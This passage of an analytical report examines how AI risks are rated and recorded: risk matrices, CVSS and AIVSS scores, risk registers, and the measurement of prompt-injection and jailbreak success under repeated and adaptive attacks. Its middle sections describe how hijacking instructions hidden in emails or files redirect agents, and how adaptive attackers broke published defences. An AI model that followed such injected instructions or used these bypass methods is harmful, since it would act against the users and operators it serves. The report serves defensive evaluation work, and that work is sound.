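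Vatanpour and colleagues expect this negative relationship between frequency and severity in many real settings, because safety work has already made the most serious events rarer. They looked for the problem in Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), and the "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the real infections that the matrix rated medium still carried more risk than those it rated low. The matrix rated smaller risks above larger ones only after the researchers added invented data points that followed the same trend. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

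Risk matrices can also underrate common failures. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under MIL-STD-882C, a US military standard. One spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. The matrix rates the frequent leak medium and the weekly leak high, because each ounce is negligible on its own.

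### Two failures with the same score

Suppose that an AI assistant has two failures, A and B. A is common and cheap, and B is extremely rare and ruinous.

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood per session | 30% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Likelihood band | 5 | 1 |
| Loss when it occurs | $100 | $1 billion |
| Severity band | 1 | 5 |
| Matrix score | 5 | 5 |
| Expected loss per session | $30 | $1,000 |

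The scores tie, although B's expected loss is 33 times as large. Such ties also occur without multiplication. The MIL-STD-882C matrix, which uses words instead of scores, rates both a frequent negligible hazard and an improbable catastrophic one as medium. A matrix that met all of Cox's requirements would colour both failures green.

New evidence that B is worse would not necessarily change its score. If the loss were $50 billion, B would still be in severity band 5. If the lowest likelihood band covered everything up to 1%, B could become 10,000 times as likely and stay in that band.

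A better grid can preserve the difference. It has six likelihood bands starting at one in a million and eight severity bands starting at $100, with each band covering a factor of ten. The assessor adds the band numbers, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. A then scores 6 + 1 = 7 and B scores 1 + 8 = 9. Each point represents a factor of ten, so the grid puts B ahead by a factor of about 100. The true factor is 33, so the estimate is rough, but the order is right. This grid needs 48 cells and a likelihood estimate that somebody has to defend.

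### What expected loss leaves out

Expected loss ranks B above A, but this average can mislead when one event is large enough to end the organisation. Over 100,000 sessions in a year, A costs about $3 million. B's expected loss is $100 million, but the organisation would never actually lose that amount, because B has roughly a 90% chance of costing nothing and a 9.5% chance of costing at least $1 billion.

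The average also doesn't show whether the organisation could learn from early failures in time to limit its losses. A failure that cost $1,000 in every session would have the same expected loss as B, but the organisation could switch the assistant off after ten sessions and lose only $10,000, whereas B would give no warning before the loss occurred.

An organisation's own accounts may also understate B. A firm with $200 million in assets cannot pay $1 billion. If it counts only what it can lose, B's expected loss drops to $200 per session, and customers, insurers or the public bear the remaining $800.

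Deaths and other permanent harms add a moral difficulty. Expected loss treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as equal to one certain death. Some people accept that, but others think the risk of a catastrophe that size is worse, partly because nobody could repair it afterwards. An organisation can build this view into its rules, and the process-safety consultancy Primatech notes that the decision rules attached to risk levels often include an aversion to high-consequence events. A rule that sends every potentially catastrophic failure to the board, whatever its likelihood, would treat B differently from A despite their equal scores.

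### Severity scores from software security

Security teams often use a ready-made score instead of designing a matrix. The most common is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The assessor records how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is and what privileges it needs. The assessor also records whether the attack leaks data (confidentiality), lets someone alter it (integrity) or stops the service (availability).

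CVSS suits the bank's finding reasonably well, because a leaked address is a loss of confidentiality. It is a poor fit for Llama Scout's self-harm instructions, because a flaw scores zero if it has no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. No data leaked, nobody altered any records and the service kept running, so an assessor has to record a zero or stretch the meaning of "integrity" to cover dangerous advice.

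Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested CVSS and three other schemes on 56 attacks against language models, covering seven types from jailbreaks to model theft. The scores varied little from attack to attack, though schemes with more general factors separated the attacks better. They attribute the low variation to scoring factors designed for technical flaws.

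The scoring method could also explain the study's result. The researchers averaged scores from three language models, and averaging tends to flatten differences. As a check, they scored nine known software flaws the same way and matched the official CVSS ratings exactly in seven cases. But those ratings were already public, so the models may have seen them in training. The study's result is consistent with the gap in CVSS's categories but is weak evidence of its size.

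OWASP has developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents, systems that plan and act through external tools. Version 0.8 appears to be the latest, and Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates it to 19 March 2026. It starts from a CVSS version 4.0 score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

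AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten characteristics, including autonomy, access to tools, memory across sessions and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 0.67 to 1.

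A flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 and a working demonstration gets a final AIVSS score of 7.2 in a simple assistant with a factor sum of 3, because the uplift is 4 × 0.3 × 0.97, or about 1.2. In a highly autonomous agent with a factor sum of 9, the same flaw scores 9.5. OWASP's bands rate the first score as high and the second as critical. AIVSS therefore includes part of the deployment harm that a CVSS base score misses, which is what the compromised system could go on to do. The mitigation factor can have just as large an effect. At its minimum of 0.67, it reduces the agent's score from 9.5 to 6.4, which is medium, so the rating depends heavily on whether the mitigations work.

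AIVSS is less useful for harmful content. Suppose an assessor gives the self-harm finding a CVSS score of zero and the chatbot has a factor sum of 2.5. The AIVSS score is 2.4, and a rude joke from the same chatbot would get the same score. OWASP designed the system for security risks in agents, not for this kind of failure.

The ceiling of 10 also compresses differences among the most serious cases. OWASP warns users not to average scores, because a rise from 5 to 6 does not represent the same increase in harm as a rise from 9 to 10. It sensibly advises them to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent and to compare severity bands instead of decimals, but this makes the final rating coarse again.

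### The case for coarse ratings

People have good reasons for using coarse ratings. A group can place thirty risks on a matrix in an afternoon, and arguing about where each one belongs may be more useful than the rating itself. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* strongly recommends matrices, partly because a company can put catastrophic AI risks on the same grid as its other risks. However, JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve risk decisions.

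Coarse ratings may also protect against false precision. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a paper on electric aircraft safety, argues that rankings based only on exact numbers can mislead because safety is not an exact science. If a risk register gives B a probability of 0.000001, the number looks measured, but it is probably a guess.

This is a strong objection to single numbers but a weaker one to ranges, which Krisper recommends. Suppose the assessors can only place B's likelihood between one in ten million and one in 100,000. Its expected loss is then between $100 and $10,000 per session. That range is very wide, but all of it is above A's $30.

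The international standard for risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, lists rapid ranking as a strength of matrices and significant variation between raters as a limitation. It therefore does not support another common defence of simple scales, that different people can apply them consistently. Recent studies of AI harms give mixed evidence on this.

The least encouraging result comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models on five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation for severity of potential harm was 0.186, below a common minimum of 0.40 for acceptable reliability. Only about 19% of the variation in the severity ratings reflected real differences between the responses.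 Disagreement was among the highest for responses about suicide and self-harm.

The figure may partly reflect how little the responses varied, since it is hard for raters to agree on very small differences. The psychiatrists' ratings typically differed by only about half a point. But the disagreement was systematic, and in interviews each psychiatrist described a different and coherent view of what a safe response does, so more training would probably not remove it.

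The psychiatrists' severity ratings also had a correlation of 0.914 with their ratings for likelihood of harm. They seem to have formed one overall impression of danger and recorded it twice. This is a problem for a risk matrix, which depends on two separate judgements. An assessor who did the same would have trouble placing failure B, which belongs at opposite ends of the two scales.

Other studies found better agreement, especially on comparative questions. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, four raters agreed only moderately on severity. Their median ratings of harmfulness ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.99). *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 AI incidents involving children. In a sample of 150, agreement between coders was acceptable on the category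 of harm but only moderate on which incidents to flag as worst cases.

These results support using coarse ratings to sort findings, but give little support for a fixed threshold. If one rater scores a finding 2 and another scores it 4, a rule that requires action at 3 will apply or not depending on who rated it.

### From the rating to the risk register

The rating next goes into a risk register, a list with one row per risk. A typical row has a description, the likelihood, the severity, the resulting rating, an owner and a planned response. The register preserves severity well if the row describes the consequence in words or gives a range of losses, and poorly if the row contains only the rating.

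Large organisations then combine their risk registers. In October 2026, NIST published a draft revision of its guidance on this, SP 800-221, which is open for comment until 7 December. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), as the draft is titled, describes technology risk registers as input to a risk profile for the whole enterprise. NIST's announcement describes the approach as "aggregating and normalizing risk information across domains", where normalising means putting different risks on a common scale. The domains include AI, and the draft recognises several ways to quantify risk.

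The choice of method determines whether executives can still see B. With 100,000 sessions a year, the two failures could reach them in any of these forms:

| Method of combining A and B | What executives see | What happens to B |
|---|---|---|
| Average the matrix scores | 5 out of 25 | It disappears |
| Count risks by rating | Two medium risks | It looks the same as A |
| Add the expected losses | $103 million a year | It supplies 97% of the total, but the total does not show that the loss would come all at once |
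| Plot the chance of exceeding each level of loss | A nearly certain loss of about $3 million, and a 9.5% chance of losing $1 billion or more | It remains visible |

The last method produces a loss exceedance curve, which Krisper recommends comparing with the amount of risk the organisation is willing to take. The curve requires probabilities and losses for each risk, and nobody can recover those from a column of scores. Scores do not add up properly either. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* points out that two risks in the lowest category do not necessarily have the same priority as one risk in the category above.

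Normalising can also change whose harm the register records. In NIST's financial, mission and reputational terms, the self-harm finding could mean the cost of a lawsuit and some bad publicity, which are poor measures of the harm to the user. A company that also follows ISO/IEC 42001, which includes harm to individuals, would need a separate entry for the user.

### From the register to the control

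The last conversion has only two outcomes, met or not met. Severity makes little difference to MEASURE 2.7 because the organisation can mark it as met for both A and B once it has tested for them and recorded the results.

Severity matters more for MEASURE 2.6, which depends on the organisation's risk tolerance, so an error in the rating can change the decision. Suppose the organisation accepts any risk with a matrix score of 6 or less. Both failures score 5, so a manager accepts them and the organisation marks the control as met. If the tolerance were instead an expected loss of $100 per session, the organisation could still accept A but would have to reduce the risk from B before marking the control as met.

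## What happens to information about attackers who adapt?

Suppose a company's risk register contains the entry "prompt injection: tested 3 March, attack success rate 1%". Prompt injection means hiding instructions in an email, web page or file so that an AI agent reads and follows them. The entry omits how many times each attacker tried, whether they changed their approach after a failure, what they knew about the safeguards and when they gave up. A real attacker decides most of these things. A system that would resist a determined attacker for months and one that would fail in an afternoon could both produce the same 1%, and the company satisfies MEASURE 2.7 in either case.

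### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, that is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500.

The formula assumes that every prompt is equally likely to work, but an average success rate doesn't show whether that is true. Two hypothetical systems could both average 1% when every prompt has a 1% chance of working on the first, while only some prompts work on the second.

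| | Evenly weak: every prompt works 1% of the time | Weak in spots: 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with each prompt | 1% of prompts succeed | 1% of prompts succeed |
| 100 attempts with each prompt | 63% of prompts succeed at least once | 1% of prompts succeed at least once |
| Next attempt with a prompt that has already worked | 1% chance of success | Certain success |

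The system that is weak in spots is safer if each prompt stands for a different goal, because the attacker cannot achieve 99% of the goals, however long they keep trying. It is more dangerous if the prompts are different wordings of one goal, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it every time and share it with others. The bank's assistant was closer to the second case, since the approach that finally worked kept working in most repeats.

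If attempts succeed 1% of the time on average, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts on each prompt should succeed at least once on between 1% and 63% of prompts. The figure is 1% if a few prompts always work and the rest never do, and 63% if all prompts are equally likely to work. Real systems usually fall somewhere between the two. Equal prompts give the upper limit because the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, rises more slowly as the success rate per attempt, p, increases. This limit assumes independent attempts, so it does not apply to an attacker who learns from failures.

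An attacker can spread attempts across many victims. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them. With an average success rate of 1%, the attacker can expect about ten successes, whether the weakness is spread evenly across the agents or concentrated in some of them.

Repetition also has a cost for the attacker, because it makes detection more likely. If each failed attempt carries a probability d of a permanent ban, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

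p / (p + (1 − p)d)

For p = 1% and d = 5%, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is about 17%, whereas an attacker who could continue forever would be almost certain to succeed. This benefit disappears if the attacker can open another account. The meaning of a 1% success rate therefore depends partly on the company's monitoring, which is also missing from the register entry.

### Published rates by number of attempts

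Some developers now report how attackers' success rates grow with the number of attempts, usually in a system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives these figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives them for its successor, Opus 4.6, from a February 2026 card. Anthropic published figures for Opus 5 in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. All the rates below are for prompt injection.

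| Model and test | Success per attempt | Success after repeated attempts | What the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 5, a newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% after 10, 4.8% after 15 | 3.9%, 5.8% |
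| Opus 5, coding tasks, automated attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 scenarios (67.5%) after 200 | 99.6% |

Every observed figure is below the prediction, which suggests that these models' weaknesses are concentrated to some degree. Extrapolating from a single attempt would therefore overstate the risk, especially for long attacks. But the single-attempt figure alone badly understates it. Someone who copied 2.68% into a register would not know that the attacker got into two thirds of the scenarios.

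The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without extra safeguards, according to VentureBeat. With a graphical interface and the safeguards on, the attacker succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt. If a register has only one row for "Opus 4.6", no single number in it can represent both results well.

Fable 5.1 did best on the newer Gray Swan benchmark, with an attack success rate of 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The strongest competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most other leading models were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic notes that the rival models ran on their public services, which may include additional safeguards, so even on this shared benchmark the comparison isn't entirely like for like.

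### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when two attack success rates can be compared. They treat a success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. The trial's result matters because it allows an inference about future patients, and a red team's result matters because it allows an inference about future attacks. Three things define the quantity that a success rate estimates:

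- the success criteria, which state what counts as undesirable behaviour
- the distribution of goals, which states what attackers want and how often
- the conditions, which include the attackers' resources, information and constraints

A comparison is sound if it meets two requirements. The underlying quantities must be comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and each rate must validly measure its own quantity. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails the coherence requirement, however large the trials are.

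They found the same mistake in a published comparison. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, and 31% for an established one. But their method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while the other method generated only one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

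To separate the effect of the jailbreak from the effect of repeated attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests on two versions of Meta's Llama 2. They drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings, some of which made the output more random than others. The average success rate for a single response stayed at about 20%, except under the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness. More random output spread success more evenly across requests. It made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had practically none, and a small chance grows quickly over 49 tries.

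Another experiment used no jailbreak. Llama 2 was given 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, each repeated 50 times under a very random setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had reached 88%, and a single plain request had succeeded 31% of the time. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repeated attempts may explain most of the success that seemed to come from sophisticated methods.

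A rate can also be invalid because the judge makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates can still be 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system.

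The effect is worse when the true success rate is low. With a judge whose false positive rate is 1%, the measured success rate would be 1% for a system that never fails. If the judge's mistakes were independent and the tester counted a request as a success when at least one of 100 tries was judged successful, the measured rate would be 63%. Testers who allow more attempts therefore need a more accurate judge, or a person who checks the successes.

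The requests may be a poor sample of harmful goals. One of the 160 "harmful" requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one request in ten.

They add that correcting these problems afterwards usually requires very detailed logs, and they ran new experiments because the existing logs were insufficient. This is a strong reason to record each attempt in its own row, as Dreadnode's export does. Their criticism doesn't apply to red teaming that only aims to show that a failure exists, so the bank's finding would still be a finding if nobody had calculated a rate.

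### Attackers who change their approach

The repeated-attempts formula describes an attacker who learns nothing. In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, measured how much learning helps an attacker. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a recent model. The agent worked in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated settings that includes office software and a bank. In each scenario, it received a legitimate task and came across data containing a malicious instruction.

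The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of scenarios. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then developed new attacks for this model, using a random sample of the office tasks. Their best attack succeeded 81% of the time on held-back office tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker may not need to know the target's exact circumstances. The model was much more robust than its predecessor against the existing attacks, so a company that tested only with those would have recorded an improvement.

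CAISI also repeated its attacks 25 times for each of five malicious tasks, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Data theft had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against dismissing it on that basis. Running a malicious script was serious and often succeeded. An average over the five tasks depends on how many of each kind the tester included, so it loses information about both severity and adaptivity.

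The widest comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero for attackers. For each defence, they chose a method they expected to work and adapted it, with ample computing power. They checked the successes by hand to make sure that they had not merely fooled the judge. Most of the defences fell more than 90% of the time:

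- Two defences that add instructions to the prompt had rates as low as 1% against fixed attacks and above 95% against adaptive ones.
- MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, went from 2% to 96%.
- PIGuard, a separate detector, held up better than most detectors, but the attacker still succeeded 71% of the time.
- MELON, which relies on a check hidden from the attacker, fell 76% of the time to an attacker who didn't know about it and 95% of the time to one who did.

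The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the fixed attacks succeeded in none, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the humans collectively succeeded in all of them.

These results show that the defences can be broken, but not how much effort an ordinary criminal would need to break them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a well-resourced attacker, as is standard in security research. They argue that a defence isn't secure in any strong sense if a day of computing on ordinary hardware can break it. A bank might reasonably reply that needing a day of computing would deter most of its attackers. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

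Anthropic's September card shows the same dependence on the attacker for current models. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same scenarios, the success rate per attempt against Opus 5, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, rose from 2.68% with the weaker attacker to 90.93% with the stronger one. Of the four models tested this way, Opus 5 was the second most robust against the weaker attacker and the least robust against the stronger one. A test with a weak attacker may therefore not even show which product is safer.

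Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually have neither advantage. This is a fair reason not to read the stronger attacker's 90.93% as a forecast, but it applies equally to the weaker attacker's 2.68%, since that attacker had both advantages too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published later that month, describes the newer model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it reports. A compliance officer who copied that description would need to know which attacker it referred to.

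### Measuring effort in time

A success rate is an awkward measure when one discovery can make most later attacks succeed. Suppose a tester fails for six hours and then finds a jailbreak that works on nearly every request. The success rate is zero for the first six hours and close to 100% afterwards, so the average depends mainly on when the tester stops. The time to the first success is more informative, and NIST's Playbook already suggests a version of it, time-to-bypass.

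AISI uses this measure in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report is the institute's first public overview, dates from December 2025 and draws on two years of testing. AISI reports that it found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, in every system it had tested. It also compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's, or about 40 times as long.

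A pass-or-fail record would show no difference between these systems, because both failed. The time needed to break them shows that the safeguards improved, but unevenly. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, the head of AISI's red team, reports that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with published weights were about 15 times easier to compromise. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

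Time has its own weaknesses as a measure because it depends on who is attacking and doesn't account for machine effort. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours. In another attack that The Star describes, the team used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts. Because of these weaknesses, security evaluators under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products, rate expertise and equipment as well as time.

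The two times behind the 40-fold difference also measure different kinds of work. The expert defeated the first system with a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else took to find it. The second system required a new jailbreak. If the expert had published that jailbreak, the next attacker might also have needed only minutes.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to attack 13 leading models. The participants broke every model at least once, though some far more often than others. In later tests, attacks that had worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. A company that uses one of the weaker models may therefore face attacks that somebody else has already developed, in which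 case the hours its own red team spent would overstate the effort an attacker needs.

If one expert attacks a system for five hours without breaking it, the accurate entry is "not broken in five hours by one expert". That entry gives a lower limit on the time that expert needs to break the system under those conditions. Recording the result as "passed" leaves out both the limit and the conditions.

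### Patching the reported example

The same information can disappear again when the organisation repairs the system. Suppose the bank blocks the approach that worked in the forty-first conversation. The tester repeats it ten times, it fails every time, and the bank closes the finding. A fall from seven successes in ten to none looks like the verification that clause 8.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires. But the assistant can still access every customer's account, and the tester's warning about payment records probably never reached the register.

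Repairing the whole class of failure would mean preventing the assistant from retrieving any account except the logged-in customer's, whatever anyone typed. This would probably cost more, and some services might stop working. If the control requires only evidence that the bank has dealt with the reported failure, the cheaper repair also satisfies it.

Blocking known attacks tends not to protect against new ones. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that developers had trained on collections of known attacks, which is much more thorough than blocking one example. Their adaptive attacks defeated all three, and Circuit Breakers failed every time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed. In that field, training against attacks that the developer kept improving did produce meaningful robustness, at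 least against the kinds of attack used.

Developers often report how well a fix works against the technique that prompted it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier, a model that screens for attacks. The classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that led to US export controls "in over 99% of cases". That is a good result, and broader than blocking a single prompt, but the figure covers only that technique. An attacker who knows about the classifier will probably try a different one.

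A perfect score can have the same limitation. In Anthropic's September test of agents that use a web browser, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in any of 110 scenarios when its strongest safeguards were on. Without them, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded. But the testers were reusing attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and had no chance to adapt them to the safeguards.

A better retest would tell a tester how the flaw was repaired and allow new time to get around the repair. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human red teamers about every defence in the system. The result would be less tidy than ten failed repeats of the original attack, because the tester might return with a new finding instead of closing the old one.

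### The case for fixed tests

Fixed tests are as repeatable as any other benchmark, but adaptive tests are not. Fixed tests are also cheap enough to run after every update, so they can catch regressions (old failures that return when something else changes). If attackers' success rate in an adaptive test rises from one year to the next, the system may have got worse or the company may have hired a better red team. Nasr and colleagues accept that their own figures are not necessarily comparable across defences.

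Anthropic's first coding test shows what reusing an attacker can reveal. Gray Swan trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.68% against Opus 5. The cause was a safeguard that passed requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, when a classifier for dangerous cyber requests was triggered. Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Using the same attacker made this problem easier to find, because a change in the attacker could not explain the difference.

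However, fixed tests do not stay fair indefinitely. Gray Swan builds its benchmark from attacks submitted in competitions, and models targeted in those competitions tend to do worse because participants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of its comparison. A set of attacks also becomes a weaker test as developers train against it. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

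Failing a fixed test is strong evidence of a problem, because even an attacker who can only copy old attacks would succeed. Passing it mainly shows that those attacks no longer work. That may be most of what a company worried about opportunists needs to know. But if a company's assistant could cause a catastrophe, the attackers who matter most are probably those willing to try something new.

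## Can a passed test show that a rare, catastrophic failure is unlikely?

A company that passes a fixed test learns little about attackers who try something new, but it learns something about how often the system fails on inputs like those in the test. How much it learns depends mainly on the number of trials and how rare the failure is. Passing a test of ordinary size can be strong evidence that the system fails less often than once in a hundred uses, but it is almost no evidence that the system fails less often than once in a million.

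### The rule of three

Let p be the harm rate, the probability that a single use or test produces the harmful outcome. The probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n.

To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this probability to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the answer is approximately

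p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. For 520 trials with no failures, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one failure in 174 uses. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures.

A system at that limit would fail about 5,700 times in a million uses. The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true number may be zero. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses, and describes this as a first approximation that assumes independent uses under fixed conditions.

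Much lower rates can matter for popular products. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a million could occur thousands of times daily. A tester would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the 95% upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million.

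### How far a clean result should change a belief

People who decide whether to release a system usually start with some view of its risk. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test result should move that view. Kaur compares an elevated harm rate, p, with an acceptable one, rp, and usually sets r to 0.5, so that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

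Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. For a test of 520 prompts that compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower their probability for the higher rate from 50% to about 44%.

Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The table gives Kaur's figures for 520 prompts and the resulting probability for someone who starts at 50%.

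| Elevated harm rate (the acceptable rate is half) | Evidence from a clean result | Probability of the elevated rate after a clean result | Evidence from exactly one failure | Probability of the elevated rate after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits | 7% | 2.8 bits | 13% |
| 0.5% | 1.9 bits | 21% | 0.9 bits | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 bits | 44% | 0.6 bits | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits | 49% | 0.96 bits | 66% |
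| 0.001% | 0.004 bits | Just under 50% | 1.0 bits | 67% |

At 1%, the clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, but both point towards the lower rate. A tester should expect about five failures in 520 trials at a rate of 1%, and two or three at 0.5%. One failure is fewer than either, so it is mildly good news. Kaur notes that a single failure starts to point the other way at a certain rate, about 0.27% for a test of this size.

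For rarer harms, the tester expects no failures whether the rate is acceptable or elevated, so a clean result is weak evidence for either. A failure is stronger evidence because it is nearly twice as likely under the elevated rate. At a rate of about 0.13%, a clean result and a failure are equally strong evidence.

For rare harms, one failure provides at most one bit of evidence because Kaur's two rates differ by a factor of two. If the acceptable rate were a hundred times lower than the elevated one, a single failure could provide up to 6.6 bits, but a clean result would provide only about twice as much evidence as before. Choosing a different pair of rates therefore does little to make a clean result more informative.

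When testers can reproduce a failure, they also know that the system can produce the harmful output. Clean results provide little evidence about whether it can, and Kaur treats this question separately from the harm rate. The bank's finding shows that its assistant can reveal addresses, however many other conversations go well.

### The rate below which benchmarks stop helping

Kaur rearranges the likelihood ratio to find how many clean trials a decision maker needs. If τ is the largest acceptable value of Λ (0.5 to halve the odds of elevated risk, 0.01 to cut them a hundredfold), then

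n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

Halving the odds takes 138 prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, but 13,862 if it is 0.01%. Any limit on the size of a test therefore implies a harm rate below which a clean result cannot meet the standard. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the limit of what is feasible. With τ and r both at 0.5, the boundary is

0.693 / (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 in 100,000

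Below that rate, no fixed benchmark within the budget can even halve the odds of elevated risk. A hundredfold shift would raise the boundary to about 9 in 100,000.

Running more trials lowers the boundary. With a million trials and the original standard, it falls to 1.4 in a million. A large developer may be able to run that many, since OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm falls below the boundary, because the relevant rates are disputed and largely unmeasured.

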